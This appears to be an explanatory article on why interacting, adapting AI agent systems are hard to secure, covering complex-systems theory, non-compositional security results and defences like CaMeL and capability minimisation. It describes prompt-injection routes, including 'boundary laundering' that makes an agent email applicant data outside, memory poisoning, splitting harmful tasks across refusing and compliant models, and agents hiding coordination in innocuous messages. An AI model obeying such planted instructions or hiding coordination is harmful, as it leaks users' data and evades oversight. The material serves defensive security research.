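# Security of complex adaptive systems: why interacting and adapting AI systems are hard to secure, and the tools for analysing them

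## What a complex adaptive system is and what it means to secure one

A complex adaptive system is a set of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their environment, without full central control. Ant colonies, immune systems, cities and stock markets are the usual examples. The sociologist Walter Buckley coined the term in 1968, and researchers around the Santa Fe Institute, founded in 1984, developed the idea into a field of research. Groups of AI agents are a newer example. An agent here is a program, usually containing a language model, that observes, decides and acts with some independence. One agent may bargain with another over a hotel room, or leave notes that a hundred others read.

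Securing a complex adaptive system means preserving a stated property of it while someone deliberately tries to break that property. The property might be that a password stays secret, or that a group's vote reflects what its members found. The system keeps changing while it is being defended, partly in response to the defence.

### The definition and its soft edges

John Holland's *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) defines these systems as having large numbers of components, often called agents, that interact and adapt or learn. They share four features. Many agents send and receive signals at the same time. An agent's actions depend on the signals it receives (IF this arrives, THEN do that). Its rules form modules that it can recombine to handle new situations. Agents also change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance. Adaptation involves two hard problems. The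 first is working out which of many earlier steps earned a delayed reward, as a chess player must after a loss. The second is finding new rules that are better than random ones. An attacker can exploit adaptation by falsifying the reward or planting a new rule.

Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist of the Santa Fe school, put more weight on the absence of central control. In her definition, which *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) adopts, the components follow simple rules and nothing controls them centrally, yet the network as a whole processes information in sophisticated ways and adapts. Interaction in such a system is nonlinear when effects are out of proportion to causes. For example, ten extra requests per second barely affect a server that is handling 80 and can handle 100, but they overload one that is already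 handling 95. Self-organisation is order across the whole system that arises from local interactions, as when birds flock without a leader. Co-evolution is mutual adaptation, and *Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (Norman and Koehler, 2017) describes computer security this way, with attackers and defenders adapting to each other over time.

An emergent property is one that a whole system has but none of its parts has alone, and that arises from the parts' interaction. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling a model's ability emergent just because it is sudden or surprising. To call it emergent, they require a shorter description of the whole that still predicts what it will do, just as pressure and total mass describe a fluid without tracking its molecules.

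The "no part has on its own" clause also needs checking case by case, by measuring the members alone before calling a group's bias emergent. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language-model agents played a repeated game in which two players gain by choosing the same name, and whole populations settled on one name although nobody organised it. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, describes populations of 24 to 200 such agents as developing collective biases that no individual agent has. The runs seem to give that description only mixed support. When the only names were Q and M, all 40 runs ended on M. With F and J, 24 of 40 ended on F, and a fair coin would give at least that many about 13 per cent of the time. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the populations settled on A, but single agents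 already favoured A before they had played anyone.

None of this amounts to an agreed definition. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) found no concise definition that all disciplines accept, and argued that some of the features scientists usually list are neither necessary nor sufficient. In *An Interview with Melanie Mitchell* (Snodgrass, 2011), Mitchell called her own informal definition of complexity "somewhat circular" because it uses words like "adaptive" and "emergent" that have no precise meaning yet. Holland was relaxed about this because biology advances without a sharp definition of life or of species. A rough definition is probably enough for security work, provided the analyst can identify the particular feature that an attacker would use.

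### Complicated systems and distributed systems

A system can have many parts without being complex in this sense. Ottino's *Engineering complex systems* (2004) uses an elaborate mechanical watch as an example of a system that is merely complicated. A watchmaker can understand each piece in isolation and reassemble the watch from its pieces. The watch does not adapt, and one bad defect may stop it. Amaral and Lee's *Engineering Complex Systems* (2006) makes the same distinction using a trip to Mars. Radiation shielding, weightlessness and landing are very complicated problems, but engineers can solve each separately and combine the solutions. But a colony that grows its own food and makes its own oxygen needs an ecosystem, which exists only as a whole. Biosphere 2, a sealed dome that cost $150 million, tested the idea. Eight people lived inside it from 1991 to 1993, while crops did badly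 and oxygen fell by 25 per cent.

Ordinary distributed systems are a closer comparison for interacting AI agents. van Steen and Tanenbaum (2016), in *A brief introduction to distributed systems*, define one as a collection of autonomous computing elements that looks to its users like a single coherent system. These elements depend on each other in ways that can cause surprising failures. Leslie Lamport described a distributed system as one in which the failure of a computer you didn't know existed can make your own unusable. AI agents can depend on each other in the same way, but they are harder to constrain. Programmers give the nodes of a distributed system common goals and fixed reactions to messages, whereas AI agents may serve owners with competing goals and adjust to what other agents do. Agents also often talk in free-form language, as Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025)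 stress in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. An engineer can list every legal message in a rigid protocol and reject the rest, but nobody can list every sentence that an agent might treat as an instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places such text in an agent's input.

### Four systems against the definition

A finished language model is extremely complicated but not adaptive when it answers one question at a time and keeps no memory between questions. Krakauer and colleagues group language models with brains and economies as complex systems that adapt or learn. That description fits during training, when the weights change in response to the data and to one another's effects, but the developer then freezes the weights. The model can still pick up a pattern from examples inside a prompt, but the next user gets the same model as before.

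A pipeline of a planner, a coder and a reviewer comes closer to being a complex adaptive system. *Agentic Hives* (2026) notes that popular toolkits for building agent teams, such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, fix the number of agents and their roles at design time. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), which ranks agent simulations by level, places role-based teams at level 4 and reserves level 5 for complex adaptive systems, in which hundreds or thousands of agents with memory learn from one another. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), would not count some pipelines even as multi-agent systems, which are a wider class. They require at least two separately addressable participants, which they call principals, so a planner-critic-verifier chain inside one principal does not qualify. A fixed pipeline does adapt a little, because the coder revises when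 the reviewer objects. But if nothing carries over to the next task, that adaptation ends with the task. The pipeline can still be insecure even when each of its agents is secure.

A hundred customer-service agents that share one memory meet the definition of a complex adaptive system, because the shared memory adapts even though the models' weights don't change. Each agent reads the memory before acting and writes down what seemed to work. A note that one agent writes on Monday changes what another does on Tuesday, and the second agent's notes change the memory again. *The CASE Framework* lists feedback through common memory and tools among the properties that make the behaviour of large deployments hard to anticipate, along with the tendency of agents built on the same base model to fail together. Sharing memory also exposes the system to poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the data or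 memory from which a system learns in order to change its later behaviour.

A market of trading programs is a clear example. Rival owners run the programs, and each program reacts to prices that the others move. An exchange sets rules and can halt trading, which is why the definition includes the words "without *full* central control". The population of programs would adapt even if each one ran a fixed strategy, because owners would retire the programs that lost money and copy the ones that made money.

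Owners could try to secure a group of AI agents by preventing them from adapting, but the agents would then be less able to respond to change. Norman and Koehler simulated a similar restriction in a large government agency that lets its computers run only approved software. Over 6,144 runs, each covering about seven simulated years, the policy generally reduced the agency's ability to adjust to a changing environment. The effect was smaller when the agency had more capacity to process approval requests. The model is abstract and the agency is hypothetical.

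### The vocabulary of attack

Security analysis starts from a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and controls, and which property the defender must protect. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker on a system of agents. An outsider controls content or services that the agents consume, such as a web page. A user has access through the normal interface. A member controls one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something they share, such as the memory store or the router. The threat model must also specify what the attacker can do, because position alone does not determine this.

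A defence that tolerates a certain fraction of hostile members can fail if the system creates new agents as it runs. Suppose the defence works as long as at most a fifth of the members are hostile, and 2 of 10 are. If each hostile agent then spawns five copies of itself, 12 of 20 members are hostile. Yang and colleagues therefore call claims about such fractions incomplete until someone specifies who counts as a member.

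The attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can read from a system or influence it. Behzadan and Munir divide it into the network of connections, the protocols by which agents cooperate, and the functions that turn decisions into action. Their drone examples show that some attacks require little breaking in and work even when the drones follow their rules correctly. If each drone reports only the few obstacles nearest to it, an attacker can scatter small decoys around one drone so that it never reports a large obstacle farther away. A fake "mission accomplished" message may also end the drones' cooperation.

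An attacker usually damages a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only those with permission can access protected information, and an attacker who works out a drone swarm's internal rules by watching it breaches this. Integrity means that the system functions accurately and as intended, which it no longer does if an attacker steers the swarm into collisions. Availability means uninterrupted service, which a blackout ends. Groups of agents have further properties that do not fit neatly into these categories, such as independence. Five agents may agree because they all read the same poisoned source, and their agreement then lacks the independence that made it useful. Yang and colleagues insist that a change in accuracy or behaviour is a security failure only if it violates a stated property.

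Much of the older work on resilience in complex systems concerns random faults, and its results apply poorly to deliberate attacks. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a drone network in which most traffic passes through two hubs, so jamming both disconnects the network. If the swarm had 20 drones and two failed at random, the chance of losing both hubs would be 1 in 190, but an attacker who knew the network's layout would target them every time. Holland noted that all the complex adaptive systems anyone has studied carefully have "lever points", where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect, and that we have no theory for finding them. His examples were benign, such as vaccines, but attackers search for the same points. The older idea of resilience as the ability to recover is also too weak for some properties, such as confidentiality. A cloud service can be running again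 within an hour of an attack, but restoring it doesn't make its customers' leaked secrets private again.

### A game with two memory stores

Game theory helps us analyse faults that somebody chooses to cause. Suppose a company keeps two memory stores for its agents and can inspect only one each night. Inspecting a store stops any attack on it. Corrupting store A unnoticed is worth 3 to an attacker, and corrupting store B unnoticed is worth 1. The company loses whatever the attacker gains. The company and the attacker are the players, and a payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of their choices. The attacker's payoffs are below.

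| | Attacker strikes A | Attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Company inspects A | 0 | 1 |
| Company inspects B | 3 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best outcome, given what the others do. If the company always inspects A, the attacker's best response is to strike B. The company's best response is then to inspect B, so the attacker moves back to A. This cycle never ends, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

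A mixed strategy instead assigns a probability to each choice. If the company inspects A with probability p, the attacker gains 3(1 − p) on average by striking A and p by striking B. These are equal at p = 3/4, where the attacker averages 3/4 whichever store it strikes. Similarly, if the attacker strikes A a quarter of the time, the company loses 3/4 on average whichever store it inspects. The two mixed strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

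If the threat were instead a random fault, equally likely to hit A or B, the company should inspect A every night, for an average loss of 1/2. But an attacker who noticed that policy would cause a loss of 1 every night. The 3/4 mix does worse against the random fault, with an average loss of 3/4, but better against the attacker. Even with only two things to protect, the best defence against accidents is not the best defence against an attacker. The calculation assumes that players know all the payoffs and that the effort of computing a strategy doesn't reduce their payoff. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to work by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass that drops the second assumption and counts that effort against the player.

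### Attack as steering

Behzadan and Munir offer a more general account, which covers attacks on systems with far too many moving parts for a table. It describes a system by its state x, a list of numbers that records the condition of every part at a given moment. The environment has a state too, b. The system then changes according to

x′ = f(x, b)

where x′ is the rate at which x changes and f is the rule of change, which they call the dynamics. An attractor is a region of states to which the system returns after a disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system ends up there.

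For example, let x measure how far a group of agents trusts a supplier, and let it change at the rate x′ = x − x³ + b, where b represents news from outside. When the news is neutral (b = 0), the system has two attractors, trust at x = 1 and distrust at x = −1. The group moves towards trust if x starts above zero and towards distrust if it starts below, so zero is the boundary between the two basins. In this example, the group starts at x = 1.

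An attack on the state changes x directly. For example, the attacker forges the group's records, x drops from 1 to −0.1, and the group then moves to −1 on its own. An attack on the dynamics works through b. The attacker leaves the records alone and supplies steady bad news, b = −0.5, which removes the attractor at trust. Trust falls below zero after about five units of time, and the attacker can then stop because the group is in the other basin. If the attacker had stopped after three units, the group would have recovered by itself. In general, an active attack is any deliberate change to x or b that takes the system into states the defender wants to avoid, while a passive attack only observes the system.

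Whether an attack is on the state or the dynamics depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. A poisoned note in a shared memory attacks the state if the memory is part of x, and the dynamics if the memory is part of the environment. Behzadan and Munir put several attacks under both headings, including the Sybil attack, in which one intruder poses as many agents.

They then measure security by the cost of a successful attack. No system withstands every attack, so the defender aims to make that cost high. The resilience of a system against a given attack is the minimum cost to the attacker of forcing it into an undesired state. Vulnerability is the inverse of the minimum cost of doing the greatest achievable damage. If costs are at least 1, vulnerability lies between 0 and 1. If the undesired state is also the worst achievable one, the two measures are reciprocals. For example,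 an attack with a minimum cost of 4 then gives a resilience of 4 and a vulnerability of 1/4.

The weak point is the word "cost", because which attack has the lower cost depends on how cost is measured. In the trust example, the forgery is a push of 1.1 and the bad news a push of 0.5, so the bad news has the lower cost if we measure only the size of the push. If we multiply size by duration, the bad news has a cost of 2.5 and the forgery has the lower cost, even though the group is the same.

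The published scores have the same problem. Behzadan and Munir gave a simulated power grid a vulnerability of 1/3, because cutting three lines caused the collapse they were aiming for. Al-Qaeda's leadership network scored 1/4, because removing four people left 71 per cent of pairs with no path between them. A program learning to play a video game scored 1/12, because its results diverged from their normal course after 12 epochs of training under attack. These scores don't show that the grid is four times as vulnerable as the game-playing program, because one counts transmission lines, the other counts training epochs, and there is no way to convert between them. The scores also depend on the unit chosen. If cutting a line costs $10,000, the grid's score is 1/30,000 when measured in dollars.

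A smaller problem is that the definition requires the greatest achievable damage, and nothing shows that 71 per cent was the greatest. Another is that an automated search found the attacks, so a three-line attack proves only that the minimum is three lines or fewer. The measure is most useful for comparisons within a single system, with the attacker's effort counted in a single unit. If reinforcing a grid raises the minimum number of lines an attacker must cut from three to five, the grid has become more resilient to line-cutting.

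Holland doubted the attractors themselves, because agents in a complex adaptive system keep revising their rules, rarely reach equilibrium and keep meeting novelty. All of this disrupts the formation of attractors, so steady states are short-lived at best. Behzadan and Munir partly agree. They call their dynamical model severely restricted for systems with many dimensions and offer two alternatives, one based on feedback loops and one on games. Holland's objection seems right for a market or a busy fleet of agents. The definition based on an attacker's effort still works, because the least effort needed to reach a bad state is a meaningful quantity whether or not the system ever settles. However, there is no longer any assurance that the system will drift back to safety after a small push, and a resilience figure holds only for the rules the agents were following when it was measured.

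### How multi-agent security took shape

Behzadan and Munir wrote about grids and drones, before teams of language-model agents existed. The name "multi-agent security" dates from a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a catalogue of multi-agent risks, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues followed with a research agenda. They argued that each discipline had only part of the knowledge needed. Cryptographers had protocols that tolerate dishonest members, but not for agents that converse in ordinary language. Complexity scientists had studied emergence without adversaries, and AI security researchers had concentrated on single models. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are open about anticipating threats that the structure of these systems makes possible, many of which have not yet been widely observed.

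The systematisation by Yang and colleagues, from September 2026, reviews 197 works, of which 115 had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations and the other 82 were newer. Its most useful contribution is a test of whether a failure depends on interaction, in which researchers remove the relation between the agents and run the attack again. If an agent obeys the same injected instruction when it works alone, the failure is an ordinary weakness of that agent. The test does not work for failures such as collusion, which cannot exist without the relation. By the survey's own count, many studies show compromises spreading between agents or hostile members swaying a group, but there is little direct evidence that agents can lastingly redirect one another's goals, or that an attacker can starve a whole system by using up the resources its agents share.

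## Why secure parts can make an insecure whole

Suppose a company tests each of its agents alone, finds that none of them can leak the payroll, and then connects them. However thorough the tests were, they don't establish whether the connected system is safe, because agents that can't leak the payroll alone may be able to do it together. The company still has to examine the combination, or find a stricter property to test for in each agent.

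Some properties hold for a whole system whenever they hold for each of its parts. If every agent that sends email always adds a legal notice, then every company email starts out with one, however the agents are connected. So the argument that secure parts can make an insecure whole has to be made separately for each property.

### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden result

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives about the smallest example possible. One agent has a capability u₁, say reading payroll records. Another has u₂, say sending email outside the company. A rule lets u₁ and u₂ together produce f, a leaked payroll, which the company forbids. To find out what a set of capabilities can lead to, we apply every rule whose requirements the set meets, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure, written cl:

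cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent passes the test and the pair fails it.

An analyst who draws the system as an ordinary graph, with only real capabilities as points, will miss this. An arrow from u to v in such a graph means that u alone is enough to obtain v. An arrow from u₁ to f would wrongly flag an agent that can only read, and an arrow from u₂ to f would wrongly flag one that can only send, so the analyst draws neither. Without those arrows, the pair can't reach f in the graph either, because anything reachable from two starting points is reachable from at least one of them. Spera instead uses a hypergraph, where one arrow can start from several points and works only when all of them are present. Spera concedes that the analyst could also keep the ordinary graph and add an artificial point meaning "u₁ and u₂".

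Spera then looked for joint requirements in 900 tool-use traces from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6 per cent. Most joint requirements are harmless, as when a travel program needs both flight and hotel results before it can price a package, so this figure is not a rate of security failures. An automated rule identified the requirements, human annotators checked about a tenth of the traces, and a replication on two more benchmarks was still pending.

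Spera acknowledges that logicians already knew of this effect and that security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine capabilities. Spera has a commercial interest, as an employee of Minerva CQ with a provisional patent on the methods. Some of the surrounding mathematics is wrong. One theorem requires each new capability to add less as the set grows, but in the example above u₂ adds one capability to an empty set and two to a set that already contains u₁. The example still holds because it does not depend on that theorem.

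If the company bans u₂ outright and checks that no agent has it, every combination of agents is safe from f, although the company loses all the legitimate uses of outside email. Spera's conclusion that checking components one by one can never give a formal guarantee about the system, however carefully engineers design the components, is therefore too strong.

### Machines that leak only when connected

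Computer scientists met this problem in the 1980s, when designing systems to hold secret and unclassified data together. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which requires that nothing cleared ("high") users do affects what uncleared ("low") users see. Daryl McCullough then showed, in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) and related work, that a system built from parts with this property may lack it. The same is true of nondeducibility, a weaker standard that requires only that low users can't work out what high users typed in.

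*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts Wittbold and Johnson's example of how this can happen. A machine tosses a coin to get a bit x and shows x to the high user. The high user enters a bit y, and the machine sends the low user x XOR y, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The low user learns nothing about y from this result, because x could have been either value, so the machine meets the nondeducibility standard.

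Now suppose a second machine takes the high user's place. It holds a secret bit m, receives x, and returns y = x XOR m. It sends nothing to the low user, so it is also secure. But the low user of the connected system receives x XOR (x XOR m), which is m. For example, if the secret is 1 and the coin gives 0, the second machine returns 1 and the output is 1. If the coin gives 1, the second machine returns 0 and the output is still 1.

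The leak requires a feedback loop, in which x goes out and y comes back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that composition preserves noninterference when there is no such feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, studied a wider family of properties, which hold when some other secret activity could have produced the same public result. Running parts side by side or feeding one part's output into the next generally preserves these properties, but feedback can break them. Refinement, where a programmer replaces a choice that the design left open with a definite one, can also break them. For example, if the programmer implements the coin as a constant 0, the low user receives y.

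Secure parts can form an insecure whole even without feedback. Suppose program A waits for ever if a secret bit is 1 and otherwise prints 0, while program B waits for ever if the bit is 0 and otherwise prints 1. A common standard called progress-insensitive noninterference accepts both, because it ignores what an observer learns from a program getting stuck. When the two run side by side, they print the secret. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that programs that each meet this standard, which practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce, can fail it when they run in parallel and every program keeps getting its turn. A version of the standard that counts what getting stuck reveals still held under these conditions.

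The usual remedy has been to require more of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a property called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. Connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Mantel (2002) found a property that is weaker than an earlier composable one but is still preserved in general when systems are combined, and showed that some security properties appear only when parts are combined. Whether a property is preserved depends heavily on how the parts are joined. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) covers systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices. It shows that some properties survive parallel composition under restrictions, but none survives a construction that lets a system behave as either of two components.

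### Properties that no single run can show

Noninterference is also hard to check because no single run of a system can show whether it holds. *Hypercontracts* (2021) uses a small circuit with a secret input, a public input and an output. For an unprivileged user, the output is allowed to depend only on the public input. Suppose the public input is 0, the secret is 1 and the output is 1. The output could match the secret because of a leak or by coincidence. If we keep the public input at 0, change the secret to 0 and see the output change to 0, then the secret caused the change.

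Engineers more often verify trace properties, such as "the agent never emails a stranger", which each run satisfies or violates by itself. In 2010 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider published a theory of hyperproperties, requirements on the whole set of a system's runs. Formally, a trace property is a set of runs and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its runs is one of the members. Xu (2014), in *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, gives average response time as another example, since we learn little about the average from one slow reply. A standard theorem for composing trace properties doesn't cover hyperproperties like noninterference, so McLean needed a separate theory.

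A monitor that reads an AI agent's logs one at a time can therefore catch a forbidden email, but it can't rule out that secrets influenced the permitted ones. To do that, it would have to compare runs or track where the data came from.

Xu goes further and treats hyperproperties as an example of emergence, because checking them requires comparing runs, which may involve interactions between components. This link is loose, since a single program on an isolated computer can violate noninterference, and comparing its runs involves no other component. Xu's other two examples are better. One is a pair of networks that can each clear an infection separately but not once they are joined, which belongs with the mathematics of spreading. The other comes from cryptography.

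### Universal composability

Cryptographic protocols let several parties compute a function of their secrets, such as the highest of several bids, while revealing only the result. Xu explains that this is possible for any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, given a standard cryptographic assumption, as long as the protocol runs in isolation. When several protocols run at once, an attacker can time messages in one to gain an advantage in another. A beginner can do the same against two chess grandmasters by playing them at once with opposite colours and relaying each one's moves to the other. The beginner is then certain to win one game or draw both, although each game is fair by itself.

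Ran Canetti's universal composability, from 2001, is a definition of security under which a secure protocol stays secure when combined with others. It compares the real protocol with an ideal version, in which a trusted party collects the inputs and returns the results. For every attack on the real protocol, there must be a simulated attack on the ideal one that is indistinguishable from it in any surroundings, whatever other protocols are running there. Because the test covers all surroundings, an engineer can put the protocol into a larger system and reason as if the trusted party were there.

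Guaranteeing that protocols stay secure when combined sometimes requires extra assumptions. In 2003 Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell showed that, for some functions, no two-party protocol is universally composable without a trusted set-up, even though those functions have protocols that are secure in isolation. Another assumption that restores the guarantee is that most of the parties remain uncompromised. Whether that is reasonable for a given network depends on how attacks spread in it.

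### When the attacker does the combining

In the cases so far, the system's owner connects the parts, but an attacker can also combine parts that have different owners. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that mostly comply. The capable model did the difficult but harmless parts of each task, and the weaker model did the easy, harmful parts. On 300 tasks that called for deliberately vulnerable code, one pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while each of its models succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time when asked directly. Splitting the task didn't explain the gain by itself, since the weaker model succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time when it did both parts.

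Other pairs gained less. One weaker model succeeded about 25 per cent of the time alone and 31 per cent with the best help. One language model wrote the tasks and another judged the results. The models are also long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current ones. A later test, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), found that training an open model on harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded model can make the open model more capable of harm. The attacker then no longer needs the safeguarded model.

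This kind of composition is harder to defend against than the others because the capable model never produces anything harmful and no single owner can redesign the connection between the two models.

### Four roles for interaction

The 43 per cent result is informative because Jones and colleagues also measured each model alone. Yang and colleagues generalise this comparison, the relation-removal test described earlier, to distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. The percentages below are invented to illustrate these roles.

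| Role of interaction | Attack success without the interaction | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 20% | 20% |
| Amplified | 20% | 60% |
| Composition-induced | 0% | 60% |
| Structurally multi-agent | No meaningful figure | 60% |

An inherited failure is a weakness that an agent already had when it joined the system. Amplification can also mean that an attack reaches further, lasts longer or gains more privileges, even if it succeeds no more often. Spera's payroll leak is composition-induced. Collusion is structurally multi-agent, so researchers have to keep the group and vary something else, such as whether members share private information.

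The comparison is easy to get wrong because removing an agent may also remove a memory store, a set of permissions and a monitor, making it unclear which change mattered. Few published evaluations isolate the interaction. Yang and colleagues advise varying one feature at a time where possible, and they single out a study of conjunctive prompt attacks in which researchers tested each fragment of a malicious prompt separately as well as together.

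Interaction can also reduce risk. Yang and colleagues note that the same architecture may be more or less secure depending on the models, protocols, roles and the property being protected. In Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, for example, one language model plans the work and controls the tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the untrusted text but has no privileged tools, so an instruction hidden there can't make it send an email, whereas a single model doing both jobs would be exposed.

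### Contracts and provenance

Engineers can respond to the non-composition results by checking the connections as well as the parts. They can do this with contracts, which state what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Information-Flow Interfaces* (2020) uses the example of a car immobiliser whose secret key must not reach the shared data bus. If another component can write to the bus, the key must not reach that component either, so connecting the two components adds an assumption. The method computes these extra assumptions and infers properties of the whole from the specifications of the parts. *Hypercontracts* can also calculate what a missing component must do, given two components and a requirement on the whole.

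*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows both the failure and the repair in language-model agents. It starts from CaMeL, a 2025 defence built on the dual-LLM pattern. In CaMeL, a planning model reads the user's instruction and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call and when. Untrusted data passes through the program as variables that the planner never reads. The data can affect which branch runs, but it can't add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

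Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator, which delegates work to the other agents, both safely handled the planted text as data. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planner read the planted text and added an email to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

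They also prove that the problem can arise in any hierarchy of agents where at least one has a tool that returns untrusted data. If that agent has a subordinate, some user instruction will make it call the tool and then send the subordinate a request that depends on the result. If it has only a superior, some instruction will make the superior call it, get the tool's output back, and call it again with a request that depends on that output. Either way, untrusted data influences what an agent takes to be its user's instruction. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough to follow such instructions, and it doesn't establish how often those instructions come up.

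The repair gives each request two channels. One carries a plain-language instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving planner can't see. The software that runs the programs enforces the separation. Every agent's plan then depends only on trusted information, and so does the plan of the whole hierarchy.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 injected tasks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the two-channel version. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents used boundary laundering, so the remaining failures came from how the agents were combined. An attacker who knew about boundary laundering would probably do better than the benchmark's attacks, which weren't designed to exploit it. GPT-5.5 resisted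 every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether the defence helps that model.

Protecting the individual agents also caused most of the drop in task success. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two-channel version lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. An agent that must fix its plan in advance can't add a step if the data later makes one necessary.

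The guarantee covers hierarchies of agents but not agents that communicate as peers or share a memory. An attacker can still influence which of the planned branches runs. The current software can also miss some indirect dependencies, such as when a value depends on an untrusted condition but contains no untrusted data.

### Taking away what an attack needs

Other defences limit what an agent can do after an attacker has misled it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran agents on seL4, an operating-system kernel that isolates programs from one another. An isolated agent that could still call every function behaved almost as before and was no more secure. The protective set-up instead gives the agent only the functions its task requires.

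Even then, the defence depends on how the system decides what a task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) tested a method that hides high-risk tools unless the system's records authorise their use. No injected instructions succeeded while the records were genuine, but 25 per cent succeeded when attackers could forge the authorisation.

Combining layers of separation can stop more attacks, but it can also block legitimate tasks. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a gate with fixed rules checked each action before the agent could carry it out. The gate cut the attack success rate from 98.3 to 43.6 per cent over 117 attacks, and adding an operating-system sandbox reduced it substantially further. With the sandbox in place, the system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks.

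In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026), Paul and Nandy combined four defences in a pipeline that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directed five specialist agents, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. They prepared 50 payloads for each of 14 kinds of injection. The success rate of the injections was 31.2 per cent when the agents had only written warnings in their prompts, and 4.2 per cent with all four defences.

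Each defence mainly helped against particular routes of attack:

| Defence added to the prompts | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at agent boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
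| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing messages did not reduce attacks through tool outputs, and filtering did not reduce attacks through messages between agents, so an owner who installed only one defence would leave another route as open as before. The headline figure of 4.2 per cent is also questionable, because the bottom row averages about 3.2 per cent when weighted by the number of attack types in each column. The same calculation for the top row gives roughly the published 31.2 per cent.

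Paul and Nandy explain the large effect of signing by saying that injected instructions can't forge a signature. This explanation is incomplete, because a signature shows only who sent a message. In the job-applicant attack, the orchestrator really did send the poisoned request and would have signed it. The provenance record attached to each message may account for much of the effect, but Paul and Nandy didn't test it separately from the signature.

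The test has other limits. The researchers refined the payloads to get past the written warnings, but not to get past the four defences. They cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85 per cent of the time. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and each published rate is the highest among the three models. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of what it checked, and the defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow of 4.8 seconds, but the paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the protected system still completed. The test also had no single-agent comparison, so the results don't show which of the 14 weaknesses were inherited and which came from interaction.

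### Contracts in ordinary language

An AI agent would need a contract something like "this message contains no instructions from strangers", but no simple test of the words can check whether a message meets it. For example, "The applicant asks that you copy ruth@email.com" might be a fact about the applicant or an attempt to redirect the data. Universal composability is similarly difficult to apply because it requires an exact description of the ideal version of the system, and it is hard to see what that would be for an agent whose job is to be generally helpful.

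Rigid message formats would make contracts easier to write, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents need free-form communication to handle a wide range of tasks. They also warn that agents can hide coordination in messages that look exactly like harmless ones, even to an observer who sees everything. A contract that only restricts what messages appear to mean would not prevent such coordination.

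The two-channel defence avoids the problem of meaning by checking where text came from. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a proposal for security contracts between agent controls, likewise tracks the origin of individual fields in structured data. But the origin of a piece of data doesn't show whether it answers the question. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw subordinate agents return data for nearby dates when they couldn't find any for the dates requested. The superior agent's program, written in advance, sometimes carried on as if it had received the right data.

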